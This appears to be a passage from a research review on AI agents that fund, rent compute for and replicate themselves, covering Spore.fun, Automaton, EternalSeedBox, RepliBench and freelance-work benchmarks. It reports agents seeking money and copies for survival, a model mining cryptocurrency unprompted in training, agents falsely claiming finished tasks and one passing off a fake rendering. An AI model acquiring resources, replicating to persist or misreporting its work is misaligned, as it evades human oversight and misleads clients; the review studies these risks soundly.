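Hu and Rong study Spore.fun, which tried to make agents pay for their own computing. Marvin Tong and his team at Phala Network, a company that rents out servers with secure enclaves, launched it on 25 December 2024 as a "Hunger Games for AI agents". Each agent runs on ElizaOS inside one of Phala's enclaves. It first issues its own memecoin, then promotes the coin on X and pays rent to Phala from the money the coin brings in.

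An agent may reproduce once its tokens reach a total market value of $500,000. A routine in its code then creates a child with a separate wallet and coin and slightly altered settings, such as how often it posts. An agent that misses the target within a set period, such as 14 days, deletes itself, and its leftover money goes into a common treasury. *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025) describes the rules differently: an agent dies when its token's value falls below a set level, and its money returns to its parent. The parent's token holders also vote on what the child will be like, although the project's motto was that only AI may create AI.

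In both versions, an agent's survival depends on the price of its token, which is a poor measure of whether the agent can pay for its server. If there are a billion tokens and the last one sold for $0.0005, their total value is $500,000, even if the agent's wallet holds only $200. An agent could therefore qualify to create a child agent while running out of money for its own server.

Hu and Rong followed the project from January to April 2025. They collected 17,214 posts from the original agent, nearly all of them replies. They also traced its descendants on the Solana blockchain and interviewed two of the core developers. The original agent had two children, named Adam and Eve, followed by generations of six, four and one. By 18 May 2025 all 13 descendants were dead. The original was still running, its token had a total value of $1.1 million, and its wallet held $114,072.

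That wallet makes the original Spore.fun agent the best candidate so far for an agent that paid for its own servers. MiniMax quotes a dollar an hour for its model, and at that rate $114,072 would buy about 13 years of continuous running, if the wallet's contents could be sold for that much. But Hu and Rong don't report what the agent paid in rent or how it built up the balance. The money came from people speculating on a memecoin, not paying for a service, and they had no reason to come back once the novelty wore off. One developer recalled that the market was "so hot" that money poured into Adam's and Eve's tokens almost as soon as they existed, so the buyers can't have been rewarding the two agents for anything they had done.

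Because the blockchain is public, traders known as snipers could watch the wallets that parent agents used to launch children, and they bought each new token in the same block in which it appeared. This left little for ordinary buyers, and the new agent lost the trading it depended on. The developers first spread each launch over seven candidate tokens, which annoyed legitimate buyers. They then had the agent launch tokens one after another, drop any that attracted suspicious early purchases, and announce the address only of one that looked clean. Hu and Rong write that snipers wiped out "Generation 1", which is hard to reconcile with the original agent's survival, so they may be numbering launch attempts here rather than descendants.

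People also intervened at other points. The developers had a kill switch, and strangers on X repeated an insult so often that it entered the agent's memory and appeared in its posts. Hu and Rong concede that the anti-sniper patches were crucial to the later generations. They ask whether agents that need this much protection are really evolving "in the wild".

Hu and Rong give more weight to a disagreement between Adam and Eve, which ran identical code. When a developer suggested adding community-proposed features to the agents' children, Adam rejected the idea on X and Eve welcomed it. Hu and Rong attribute the difference to the agents' separate memories, and explicitly not to intent. That could be right, but a language model can give different answers to the same question even with the same memory, and one pair of agents is too few to tell the two explanations apart.

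### Automaton

On 17 February 2026, a developer named Sigil Wen announced that he had built "the first AI that earns its existence, self-improves, and replicates without a human". According to the software's guide, Conway Research's *Automaton*, a person installs the open-source program and gives it a name and a starting instruction. The program then creates an Ethereum wallet, which the person can top up with a typed command. From then on, the model receives its balance in every round.

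The agent operates in one of four states, depending on its balance. In the normal state, it uses the most capable models and checks for work often. When money runs low, it switches to a cheaper model, checks less often and drops nonessential tasks. In the critical state, it does almost nothing except look for income, and it stops when the balance reaches zero.

The shipping agent pays $5 a month for its server and runs a round every ten minutes at two cents each. It spends about $3.05 a day, so its $5 lasts about 39 hours. If it ran only one round an hour in the low state, and used a model that cost a fifth of a cent per call instead of a cent, each round would cost 1.2 cents, because it would still need a one-cent web page. The rounds would then cost about 29 cents a day and the server 17 cents, so $5 would last about 11 days. But the agent would also post a sixth as often, and the cheaper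 model might write duller posts, so it would have less chance of attracting the tips it needs.

An Automaton with money to spare can start a child agent on a new server, fund its wallet and write its first instruction. Each child inherits a "constitution" of three laws, which forbid harm, require honest work and forbid deception. The first law overrides survival, so an agent should let itself run out of money rather than cheat someone. An agent can rewrite its own code but not the constitution, and its creator may inspect every change. The guide describes no separate program that checks an agent's actions against the laws, so their effect probably depends on how well the model follows them.

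The agents run on Conway Cloud, which sells servers and access to models such as Claude and GPT for stablecoins, without asking for a human account holder. OKX's *Conway's "Autonomous AI" Experiment* points out that the agents therefore have an open-source "body" but a closed-source "vital system". Wen writes in the guide that he has bought more machines to host more agents. Even an Automaton that pays its bill on time depends on Wen to keep the servers running and on Anthropic or OpenAI to keep answering its prompts.

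It is unclear whether any Automaton has earned enough to cover its own costs. Banyan Hill's *The Internet Is Being Rebuilt for Machines*, an enthusiastic investment newsletter, reported the project website's claim that the first one "is earning", but gave no amount. Conway Research's guide gives none either. Three days after the announcement, Christopher (2026) wrote in *Autonomy vs. Guardrails* that nobody had yet verified whether Conway Cloud worked at any meaningful scale. Around August, Pplware's *Até onde pode ir uma IA com uma carteira de criptomoedas* still called Automaton an experiment and described its income as only a possibility. A profit would be easy to advertise because the wallets are on a public blockchain, so six months without a figure is mild evidence that there was little profit.

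### Survival as the goal

Christopher observes that nothing in Automaton was new by itself, since agents already had wallets, x402 and programs that woke them at intervals. Wen added the rule that the agent must earn enough to keep running. Christopher finds it somewhat concerning that survival has replaced completing tasks as the design goal, given how far models have gone in some tests to avoid being turned off.

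Money limits how much work an ordinary agent can do. An Automaton has to treat every job as a way to raise its balance, and a scam raises it as well as an honest job does. Much therefore depends on the constitution's ban on fraud, particularly in the critical state, when the agent is looking for any source of income and has very little money left to pay for inference. On the other hand, ordinary code stops the agent when its balance reaches zero, regardless of the model's output. This makes an unprofitable Automaton easier to get rid of than an agent that keeps running because its developer has forgotten about a monthly card payment.

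Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, told Wen on X that the project was wrong. ForkLog's *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates* quotes his objection to "lengthening the feedback distance" between people and AI. He thought that, for now, this meant producing "slop" instead of solving people's problems. He seems to have meant the time it takes a person to notice and correct what an AI is doing. A developer who pays for an agent has a reason to check every month whether it is useful, but loses that reason if the agent pays for itself.

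According to Cryptoast's *Un agent IA autonome qui « finance sa propre existence » avec x402*, Buterin also complained that these supposedly sovereign agents would run on models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which are highly centralized companies. This complaint is in some tension with his main objection, because relying on two large companies makes Automaton less sovereign than Wen claims but also gives people a way to correct it.

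Nader Dabit, an executive in the industry, replied that crypto has always advanced through experiments, often because somebody released something weird before anyone understood the point of it. That is a fair defense of letting Wen try, but it doesn't address Buterin's question of whether the world would be better off if Wen succeeded. Christopher wanted more such experiments, preferably in controlled settings, which would partly satisfy both Dabit and Buterin.

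An agent can start looking for money even if its instructions don't mention survival. In November 2026, OhmyNews' *'사용자 사망' 알리자, AI가 가장 먼저 한 행동... 섬뜩했다* reported a trial by an open-source developer who goes by Vechen. He told several models that their owner had died and that they needed nobody's permission. By his account, one of them, Gemini 4 Neon, spent 15 minutes checking the bank balance and when its AI subscription would expire. It then opened a crypto wallet, started about 40 subordinate agents and entered online contests for AI systems, such as one for writing a tiny chess program, winning about $5 in 30 hours.

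Vechen concluded that the model no longer needed humans, but this seems doubtful given his own numbers. At a dollar an hour, a single agent would have cost $30 over the same period, and this one had 40 helpers running on his subscription. He had also connected the model to software he wrote for agents that schedule their own work and edit their own code. Together with news of a death and permission to do anything, this tool for running indefinitely gave the model a fairly strong hint to keep itself going. Nobody else has confirmed the story, and its ending is ambiguous. Vechen wrote that he cut off the agent's internet, its Google Cloud access and the contest site, "and none of it worked". OhmyNews takes this to mean that the agent stopped. It could also mean that his attempts failed, but that is less likely because the model runs on Google's machines and can't answer without an internet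 connection.

### A server for a second agent

Six days before Wen's announcement, Roland Bewick posted that his OpenClaw agent, Molty21, had "given birth". According to Cryptoast's *Bitcoin rend possible la première reproduction d’un agent IA OpenClaw*, the agent used a bitcoin wallet from the company Alby to rent a server and then buy model credits from the reseller PayPerQ. Molty21 set up a second agent, AuTomek, which began working on Alby's marketing. PayPerQ called the purchase the first documented case of an agent buying its credits autonomously.

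The purchases are believable because both sellers took bitcoin and renting a server through a programming interface is routine work for a coding agent. Bewick's claim that nobody intervened is harder to assess, because the report includes neither his instructions to Molty21 nor a log of what it did. Alby sells wallets and gained publicity and a marketing agent from the story, which is a reason for some caution about the claim. Spore.fun's agents had produced 13 children by the previous spring, although Cryptoast calls AuTomek the first AI agent to come from another.

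Molty21 also had no reported income. Cryptoast calls its bitcoin pocket money, and the funds presumably came from Bewick or Alby. The trial shows that an agent with money can buy what a second agent needs. It does not show whether AuTomek could have paid the next month's rent, which its employer had no need to test.

### Servers that multiply by fixed rules

EternalSeedBox does the same things without a language model. Dogariu and Pouwelse (2026), in *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money*, describe a fleet of servers that share freely licensed videos over BitTorrent, a system for passing files directly between users. Each server has a bitcoin wallet and costs €98 for 30 days. Every twelve hours a short program checks how many days of rent the server can still afford, which the authors call its runway:

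1. With less than two days of prepaid rent left, the server sends its remaining money to the richest other server and lets its lease run out.
2. With less than 30 days prepaid, it buys more time.
3. If it could pay for a child and still keep enough runway for itself, it rents a new server, installs its own code there and gives the child some money.
4. Otherwise it does nothing.

How much runway a parent has to keep depends on a number called caution, which changes slightly at each birth. At the starting value of 0.5 the minimum is 90 days. A parent pays for the child's first 30 days, then gives it 40% of the bitcoin that remains. Ignoring fees, this leaves the parent with

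R_after = R − V − 0.4(R − 2V)

where R is the parent's runway before the birth and V is 30 days. The term 2V covers the 30 days already prepaid on the parent's own server and the 30 days it buys for the child. With V = 30 the formula becomes 0.6R − 6, which reaches 90 when R is 160. A parent with exactly 160 days of runway therefore keeps 90 and passes on 70. Neither server can then have another child unless it receives more money.

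Dogariu and Pouwelse tested the program only in simulation. It ran almost unchanged, but on a private copy of the bitcoin network and with an imitation of the marketplace that rents out the servers. In the first run, the original server received €10,000 and no further money. The fleet grew to 33 servers within 25 simulated days, and the last one expired on day 153. Each server cost €3.27 a day, so €10,000 could buy about 3,060 days of server time in total, enough to run a single server that never reproduced for more than eight years.

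In the second run, the researchers gave the servers a simulated income of ten times the rent, partly because the test network lost about half the payments. The servers still received several times what they needed. Because the researchers' computer could not handle many more servers, they cut off the income whenever the fleet reached 60 and restored it at 40. Over 510 simulated days, the fleet had 268 births and 190 deaths and mostly stayed between 40 and 80 servers, until the computer running the simulation crashed. The run shows that the copying works when money is plentiful, but Dogariu and Pouwelse are clear that it does not show where the money would come from.

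Finding customers would be difficult. Storage on the fleet costs €241 per terabyte per month, about ten times the commercial rate, and someone who has finished downloading a video has no reason to pay the server that supplied it. According to the paper, the service might appeal to people whose material other hosts would take down. That is probably the most realistic market, and also the one most likely to attract people who should not have such a service.

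Low-caution servers reproduced about 50% faster while they had income, and cautious servers were no more likely to survive pauses in income. Dogariu and Pouwelse conclude that selection favored low caution. Their population counts make this doubtful, since by day 450, 43% of the live servers were in the most cautious third of the range and 40% were in the least cautious third. The pauses were also short, so caution had little chance to help. A fleet with unreliable income might evolve quite differently.

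### Where the money came from

The trials differ most in what came after the first payment:

| Trial | First money | Who held the private key | Later income | How long it ran | Who could end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tee_hee | Makers supplied the machine | Program in an enclave | None described | Makers locked out for seven days | Makers; X could remove the account |
| Spore.fun, original agent | Not reported | Program in an enclave | Token buyers | December 2024 to at least May 2025 | Developers, by kill switch; Phala as host |
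| Automaton | Person who installs it | The agent's own software; no enclave described | Claimed, but no amount given | Not reported | Conway Cloud; model companies could cut off access |
| Molty21 and AuTomek | Apparently Bewick or Alby | Not reported; the wallet came from Alby | None reported | Not reported | Owner of the wallet; sellers of the server and credits |
| Vechen's agent | Vechen's subscription | Apparently the agent, on Vechen's equipment | About $5 in contest prizes | Several days | Vechen; Google |
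| EternalSeedBox | €10,000 in the run without income | Each server | Simulated payments | 153 and 510 simulated days | Owner of the code; the server marketplace |

Vechen's agent is the only one reported to have earned money by doing something other people had asked for, and it earned $5. Spore.fun's original agent had far more money, but it came from buyers betting on a coin. None of the trials published a full account of income and costs, including the bills a developer paid privately, so nobody can tell whether any agent met Qu and colleagues' condition that income cover running costs.

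An agent may not need to earn its running costs for a long time, though. Marc Andreessen's gift of $50,000 to Truth Terminal would keep an agent running for more than five years at a dollar an hour, even with no other income. The earlier arguments about neglected agents are usually about income, but one generous donor or a brief craze for a token could also keep an agent running after its developer loses interest. For the next few years, that seems likelier than an agent supporting itself with a successful business.

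The column on who could end each trial also casts doubt on some of the grander claims. Qu and colleagues point out that shutting down the host stops a self-funded agent, whatever its balance. EternalSeedBox comes closest to avoiding this, because losing one server does little harm to the fleet. But every server checks the project's code repository once a minute and installs whatever it finds there without verifying who wrote it. The owner could stop the whole fleet with a single update, and so could anyone who stole the owner's password. Dogariu and Pouwelse plan to replace this update system with a vote on changes.

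### What the language model adds

EternalSeedBox follows a few lines of rules to renew its leases, rent new servers and pass on its money. Using a language model would make each of those steps more expensive and less safe, because someone could talk the model into sending its bitcoin to a stranger, which nobody can do with an EternalSeedBox server.

Artificial-life researchers had also built self-copying software with a budget before agents could hold a conversation. *Self-Replicating and Self-Employed Smart Contract on Ethereum Blockchain* (2024) describes a contract that ran on an Ethereum test network in 2022. According to Suzuki's *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026), the contract was meant to pay for its copies by selling digital collectibles of its changing form, so buyers would decide which versions spread. Suzuki's own agent runs on a test version of Solana and has a neural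 network with 416 weights. Its program charges it a fee at every step, but it has no income.

All of these systems lack a way to find someone who will pay them, and a language model should help most with that. A fixed program can sell only the service its developers thought of, whereas a model can read a contest's rules and enter a chess program the same day. Automaton and Vechen's agent earned little, which suggests that this advantage has not yet been worth much, but it is the main reason to expect self-funding agents to improve as models do.

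The other likely advantage is that an agent could repair its own code. EternalSeedBox rents all its servers from one marketplace, and if that marketplace changed its programming interface, no server could renew its lease or create a child server until a person fixed the code. A capable coding agent could read the new documentation and make the fix itself, or look for another supplier. That would make it considerably harder to get rid of than a program with fixed rules, but none of these trials tested this.

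## Laboratory tests of earning money, obtaining compute and self-replication

The field trials left it unclear how much the agents did without help. Laboratory tests make this clearer because researchers write the instructions, keep the logs and check the results. Researchers can also give several models the same task and see whether newer ones do better. However, the tests are less realistic. Releasing a self-copying agent on the internet to test it would be reckless, so researchers usually simulate the hosting company, the payment processor and anyone else the agent has to deal with.

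### RepliBench

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, has published one of the more detailed tests of self-replication. In April 2025 Black, Stickland and colleagues, in *RepliBench*, worked backward from an agent that copies itself across the internet and asked what it would have to be able to do. They divided each ability into smaller ones until they reached tasks they could test. This gave them four domains:

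| Domain | Example of a task | How the models did |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining resources | Open an account with a cloud provider, with simulated email and text-message checks | Good at renting servers and sending cryptocurrency; failed the identity check |
| Obtaining model weights | Copy a model's weights to another server, past security of varying strength | Succeeded against simple security; struggled with more realistic defenses |
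| Replicating onto compute | Set up copies on a network of machines, each able to do the same again | Could write programs that spread; struggled to set up robust copies |
| Persistence | Build a system for controlling a network of machines, to a fixed specification | Struggled to keep access for long periods |

The researchers ran five leading models on 86 tasks, which they grouped into 20 families. They scored each family by pass@10, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. For a single task with independent attempts, this is

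pass@10 = 1 − (1 − p)^10

where p is the chance of success on one attempt. A pass@10 of 50% requires a p of only about 6.7%, so a model can reach it while failing roughly 14 attempts out of 15.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the five models, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families, and on the hardest variants of 9 families. Black and colleagues concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication but were improving rapidly.

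Pass@10 is a sensible measure for an early warning, since a single success may be enough to do harm. But it overstates how well an agent would do with only one try. For example, a hosting company might block a customer after the second suspicious sign-up, and an agent that sends its money to the wrong address can't repeat the payment.

Renting servers and sending cryptocurrency were among the things the models did best, but none of them passed the identity check. The AI Security Institute infers in its blog post *RepliBench* that models would have great difficulty using the ordinary financial system without a person's help. Cryptocurrency avoids that difficulty if the server provider accepts it and asks for no documents, as Conway Cloud does. But a wallet wouldn't help with the other steps the models found hard, such as setting up a copy that keeps working. In 2025, an agent with a full wallet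 could probably have rented a server but not done much with it.

The identity check may be a weaker barrier now. The Institute expected scores on it to improve substantially with the next models.

The models also had some success persuading simulated people to give them money. This is weak evidence that they could persuade real donors, because simulated people lose nothing by giving. Truth Terminal received a real gift, but an ordinary agent is unlikely to get one.

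Some failures had little to do with ability. According to the AI Security Institute, models sometimes claimed to have finished a task without taking any action, or stopped early despite instructions not to. Others refused to continue after noticing that the environment was simulated, or skipped parts of a task that seemed ethically dubious. Someone who wanted a self-replicating agent could choose a model that refuses less, so the scores may understate what they could build.

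According to the Institute, a model that cannot do all of these tasks probably cannot replicate on its own, but one that can do them all may still fail to put them together. The inference from failure does not hold for every kind of replication. Agents that copy only their scaffold or run on published weights do not need to steal weights, so failure in the second domain is only weak evidence that they cannot replicate. They would still need a working server and a way to keep it.

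### Scores since 2025

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covers 11 of the 20 RepliBench evaluations. Success rates on these rose quickly, from less than 5% for the best model from early 2023 to more than 60% for two models by summer 2025. These appear to be ordinary rates, not pass@10, and they leave out nine of the evaluations, so they can't be compared directly with the finding that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 task families.

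The Institute adds that models are unlikely to succeed under real-world conditions. Its tasks are simplified, and a real agent would have to complete several of them in sequence without being detected. The models were still best at the early stages, obtaining money and compute, and weakest at deploying themselves and staying in place.

An average can hide that weakness. Suppose a model always succeeds in two of the four domains and 20% of the time in the other two. Its average is 60%, but if it needs one success in each domain and gets one try at each, it completes the sequence only 4% of the time. A second model that succeeds 60% of the time in every domain has the same average but completes the sequence 13% of the time. The real models are more like the first, so we would learn more from progress in the two late stages than from a further rise in the average.

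The Trends Report covers models released up to October 2025, and AI companies have since replaced all of them with stronger ones. The Institute's newer hacking results suggest how much has changed. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports results from May 2026 in which Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 completed nearly all of the longest tasks in the Institute's limited cyber test suite. Mythos Preview also completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10. In the Trends Report five months earlier, models rarely got past the first stage of a nine-stage attack on a different simulated network.

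Hacking a simulated company is a different task from self-replication, but it requires a long series of dependent steps on unfamiliar machines. To finish 32 equally difficult steps 60% of the time without retries, an agent would have to succeed at each step about 98.4% of the time. An agent that succeeded at each step 90% of the time would finish about 3% of its attempts. Real agents can correct mistakes, so they need a lower success rate than 98.4%, and ten attempts are too few for a precise estimate. Even so, models that can do this are probably better at deploying a copy than Claude 3.7 Sonnet was, so the 2025 scores are best treated as a lower bound for current models on a similar test.

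Models could do worse against opposition than these test results suggest. In the simulated attacks, the agent starts with access to the network, and the Institute says its results do not show how models would perform against defended company systems.

### Freelance work

An agent that rents a server has to pay for it every month. The 2.5% success rate that Qu and colleagues cited comes from the Remote Labor Index, which tests whether AI agents can do freelance work that a client would accept.

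*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on 240 projects, selected from completed work samples bought from experienced freelancers. The projects include product designs, architectural drawings, animated advertisements and data analysis. Each has the client's brief, the starting files and the freelancer's finished work. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. The agent receives the brief and files, and human evaluators compare its work with the freelancer's. The automation rate is the share of projects in which the evaluators judge that a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least equal to the freelancer's.

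When Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* launched in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 6 of 240 projects (2.5%). The RLI found that nearly half of the failures at that stage involved amateurish work, and over a third involved incomplete work, such as a video that stopped too soon.

Newer models do much better. In the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Anthropic's Fable 5 has a rate of 15.8%, nearly twice that of Opus 4.8. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, dates the improvement to July 2026. It and The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* give an earlier figure of 16.1%, from when evaluators had scored only 218 of the projects. Fable 5 still leads the public ranking, which does not yet include any newer model.

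Better models are only part of the reason for the increase. The first agents could spend up to $30 on each project. The Center for AI Safety later allowed $50 for most newer agents and $150 for Fable 5, whose maker charges more for each unit of text. It also gave the newer agents up to 24 hours, a powerful processor when a project needed one, and more than 30 professional programs. It added a second agent that criticized the work as a demanding client would, until it was satisfied or the budget ran out. A developer could do all of this too, so the newer score is the better guide to what an agent can do. But the gain since launch overstates how much the models themselves have improved.

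### Whether freelancing could cover an agent's costs

The automation rate leaves out the cost of failed attempts. An agent working for itself would pay for every attempt but earn only from work that clients accepted. Its expected income per attempt is the automation rate multiplied by the price, so it makes a profit if an attempt costs less than that on average.

The freelancers charged $143,991 for all 240 projects, or about $600 each, well above the $200 median because a few projects were very expensive. At those prices, the published rates imply the following:

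| Agent | Projects accepted, out of 240 | Expected income per attempt at $600 | Expected income per attempt at $200 | Most it could spend per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manus, at launch | 6 | $15 | $5 | $30 |
| GPT-5.5 | 15 | $37.50 | $12.50 | $50 |
| Opus 4.8 | 20 | $50 | $17 | $50 |
| Fable 5 | 38 | $95 | $32 | $150 |

If Opus 4.8 took on every project and spent its whole allowance each time, it would roughly break even. On the same assumption, Fable 5 would lose $55 per attempt, even though it completed almost twice as many projects to an acceptable standard. Actual costs were lower because the Center chose limits that most projects would not reach. By this rough calculation, the newer agents could be close to covering the cost of their model calls, which was not plausible for the agents of 2025.

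The calculation also favors the agent in other ways. It assumes an endless supply of clients who pay in full for good work and don't mind failures. Fable 5 failed 202 of the 240 projects, and a freelancer with that record would soon have terrible reviews. The projects came from freelancers with verified accounts on the platform Upwork, but an agent trying to open its own account could face the kind of identity check that every model failed in RepliBench. Mazeika and colleagues also excluded work that required talking to the client, so the test does not cover finding customers, agreeing on a price or dealing with complaints, all of which an agent running a business would have to do.

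The price is the least secure assumption. If Fable 5 can do a $600 job for less than $150, the client can also pay for Fable 5 directly and keep the difference. Mazeika and colleagues measure this effect as "autoflation", the percentage by which the total cost of the projects falls when a client uses the cheapest method that works for each. A self-funding agent would compete with its own customers and with every other agent running on the same model. It would need something they lacked, such as an audience or a reputation, to keep its prices far above its costs.

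However, an agent could choose its work. In the first round of results, the successes were concentrated in a few kinds of project, including sound effects, logos, report writing and data retrieval. An agent that took only jobs like these should fail much less often than the average suggests. Models are also relatively good at programming, but Mazeika and colleagues left out back-end programming because their evaluators could not easily judge it in a web browser. Qu and colleagues argued that an agent needs only one profitable line of work, and nothing in the Remote Labor Index contradicts them.

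The Center for AI Safety found that the models' success on these projects stayed flat or rose slightly with the time a person had needed, whereas in software, models usually become less reliable as tasks get longer. The models could not transcribe music, which a professional can do quickly, but they finished some illustrations in minutes that would take a person hours. An agent looking for income might therefore do best with jobs that are slow and expensive for people, as long as it knew which ones it could do.

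An agent might not know whether its work is acceptable, and the Center observes that agents tend to be too optimistic about their own work. The Center also built an automated judge from a leading model, which opened the files and decided whether a client would accept them. Even after researchers had adjusted the judge to match human ratings of earlier agents, it accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, whereas people accepted 6.25%. For Opus 4.8, the judge accepted 18.8% and people accepted 8.33%. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom and supplied it as a rendering of its 3D model, which was visibly malformed when opened.

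If agents begin to buy from each other, a client agent that checked work as badly as this judge did would pay GPT-5.5 almost three times as often as a human client would. The seller might then cover its costs with work that nobody can use.

Freelance projects are also more self-contained than most work. For this reason, Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, don't think the Remote Labor Index can show that AI can automate whole occupations, though they expect progress on it to go along with real usefulness. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models, including two newer than any in the ranking, real tasks from the research organization Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. This suggests that quality is still a problem for the newest models, though an agent might make a profit anyway,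 because people pay for plenty of work below that standard.

### Mining and copying without instructions

In all these tests, the researchers told the agent what to do. However, researchers at the Chinese technology company Alibaba reported that a model called ROME started to mine cryptocurrency during training without being instructed to. Mining means using processors to perform calculations for a blockchain in return for coins. It requires only computing power and an address to receive the coins, with no customers or identity check.

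*Let It Flow* (2025) describes the system used to train ROME. One program manages reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the system strengthens whatever led to a good result. A second program runs the attempts in sandboxes, environments meant to keep the agent's actions from affecting other machines. Agents in such a system repeatedly run code on computers that someone else pays for.

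The account comes from the people who were training the model. Outsiders would need the logs to rule out more ordinary explanations, such as an intruder or mining software hidden in a package the agent had downloaded, and to find out whether any coins reached a wallet and whose it was. If the agent did start the mining, it may have been a stray behavior that training happened to reinforce. More evidence would be needed to show that the model had a goal that required money, and still more to show that it was trying to keep itself running.

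Even on the most dramatic reading of the case, mining is a poor way for an agent to support itself. It makes money when somebody else pays for the processors and electricity, but an agent that rented processors at the market price would probably spend more than it earned. The case matters more to companies that give agents powerful computers, since they could lose money even if the agent had no wallet.

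The AI Security Institute defines self-replication in its Trends Report as a model creating copies of itself without an explicit prompt to do so, and it had found no evidence of models attempting this spontaneously. RepliBench cannot provide such evidence because the model is told to carry out each step. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a test that comes closer to measuring spontaneous replication. An agent has to keep a model service running as demand changes, while an automated process periodically shuts down parts of the service to free up resources. The researchers check whether the agent responds by deploying a complete copy of itself, including its weights, on other machines.

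This is an improvement on a direct request, but a positive result would be hard to interpret because adding copies is a normal way to keep a busy service available. To detect something like self-preservation, researchers would have to compare how the agent behaves when the process threatens the agent itself with how it behaves when the process threatens an unrelated program. If the agent copied both equally often, the copying would be consistent with ordinary maintenance.

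### A whole chain, with someone trying to stop it

Completing separate steps of replication does not show that an agent can carry out the whole process. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, a review from October 2026, calls the evidence on autonomous replication speculative. It treats RepliBench (2025) as weak evidence that models cannot replicate on their own, and a 2025 study by Pan and colleagues as weak evidence that they can. Neither study had an agent keep replicating without help through a realistic series of obstacles, such as having to acquire resources and evade detection.

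"Speculative" is a fair description of the whole chain from earning money to obtaining compute to self-replication. But the half of the evidence that points against replication is dated, because it concerns models from early 2025, and scores on the Institute's own tests rose within months.

An agent's chance of completing every step of a task depends largely on whether it can retry the steps it fails. Suppose replication takes four steps, and an agent has exactly a 50% chance of completing each one at least once in ten attempts (its pass@10). With ten attempts at every step, it completes all four about 6% of the time. With only one attempt at each, its chance is about 1 in 50,000. An agent can fail nine times without consequences when the hosting company is simulated, but each failure with a real company costs money and may draw attention.

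*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* tested the complete sequence, from breaking into a machine to setting up a working copy there. It reports that current models can do this on deliberately vulnerable machines, and that the strongest models succeed more often than those with published weights.

Nobody was defending those machines, and nearly all the other tests described here also lacked defenders. Qu and colleagues describe a race between copying and removal. The deployment tests bear on how fast agents could start new copies, and the freelance results bear on whether they could pay for them, but none of the tests measures how fast anyone would remove the copies. The AI Security Institute named end-to-end tests with realistic security as a next step for RepliBench, but warned that they are difficult to build because real systems are complex.

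The closest thing to evidence on whether rogue agents could be removed is METR's judgment that agents inside AI companies could not hide a large rogue deployment from an active investigation or keep one running against a determined effort to shut it down. Those companies own the machines and can read the agents' logs. A hosting firm that rents a server to a stranger for cryptocurrency knows much less about what is running on it and may have no reason to look.

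## What agents can do with public messages

The freelance tests did not cover finding customers, which an agent would have to do by writing to people. An agent could also use messages to raise donations, change people's opinions, pressure someone who is obstructing it, or move the price of a token. Researchers have run controlled experiments on persuasion, including persuasion to donate. The evidence on raising money in public comes from field trials with no comparison group, and the evidence on pressure and token prices comes mostly from single cases.

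### Persuasion in conversation

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on whether AI models persuade people better than skilled humans do. The experiments included 18,978 text conversations and 6,923 participants recruited online. In the first three, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with a person or a model for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was a person or a model. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about something non-political. The effects below are differences from that group in percentage points.

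The models moved opinions by about 13 points on average, more than any group of people did:

| Human persuaders | Preparation | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 selected laypeople | Among the best of 1,154 in a four-round tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Seven days' notice of the topics | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | Chose the topics; about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
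| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | About 8 more hours, practicing against the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The lead in the last row comes from the second experiment alone, where the models did slightly better than their overall average. All the debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and the best persuaders could win up to £1,000. Even so, no individual's estimated effect was above the AI average.

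The models' advantage seems to come from how much they write. Their replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, whereas the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the models to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the models' checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and their lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Across all groups, people and models that made more claims were more persuasive, and false claims persuaded people about as well as true ones. Participants could rarely tell which claims were false, so a developer who only wanted a persuasive agent would gain little by making it accurate.

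The fourth experiment involved real money. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with the control group, they gave 21.3 pence more after talking to the model and 6.6 pence more after talking to a canvasser. The model was therefore about three times as effective, but this ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be from 1.5 to 11.6 pence.

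When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the models' effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months.

### Why a public post is different

Participants in the experiment earned about £12 an hour and had agreed to have a conversation. A stranger who sees a post on X can scroll past it, and the post can't address that reader's particular doubts. A standard post on X has room for about 50 words, which is close to the message length at which the models lost their advantage, even though they could send several more messages.

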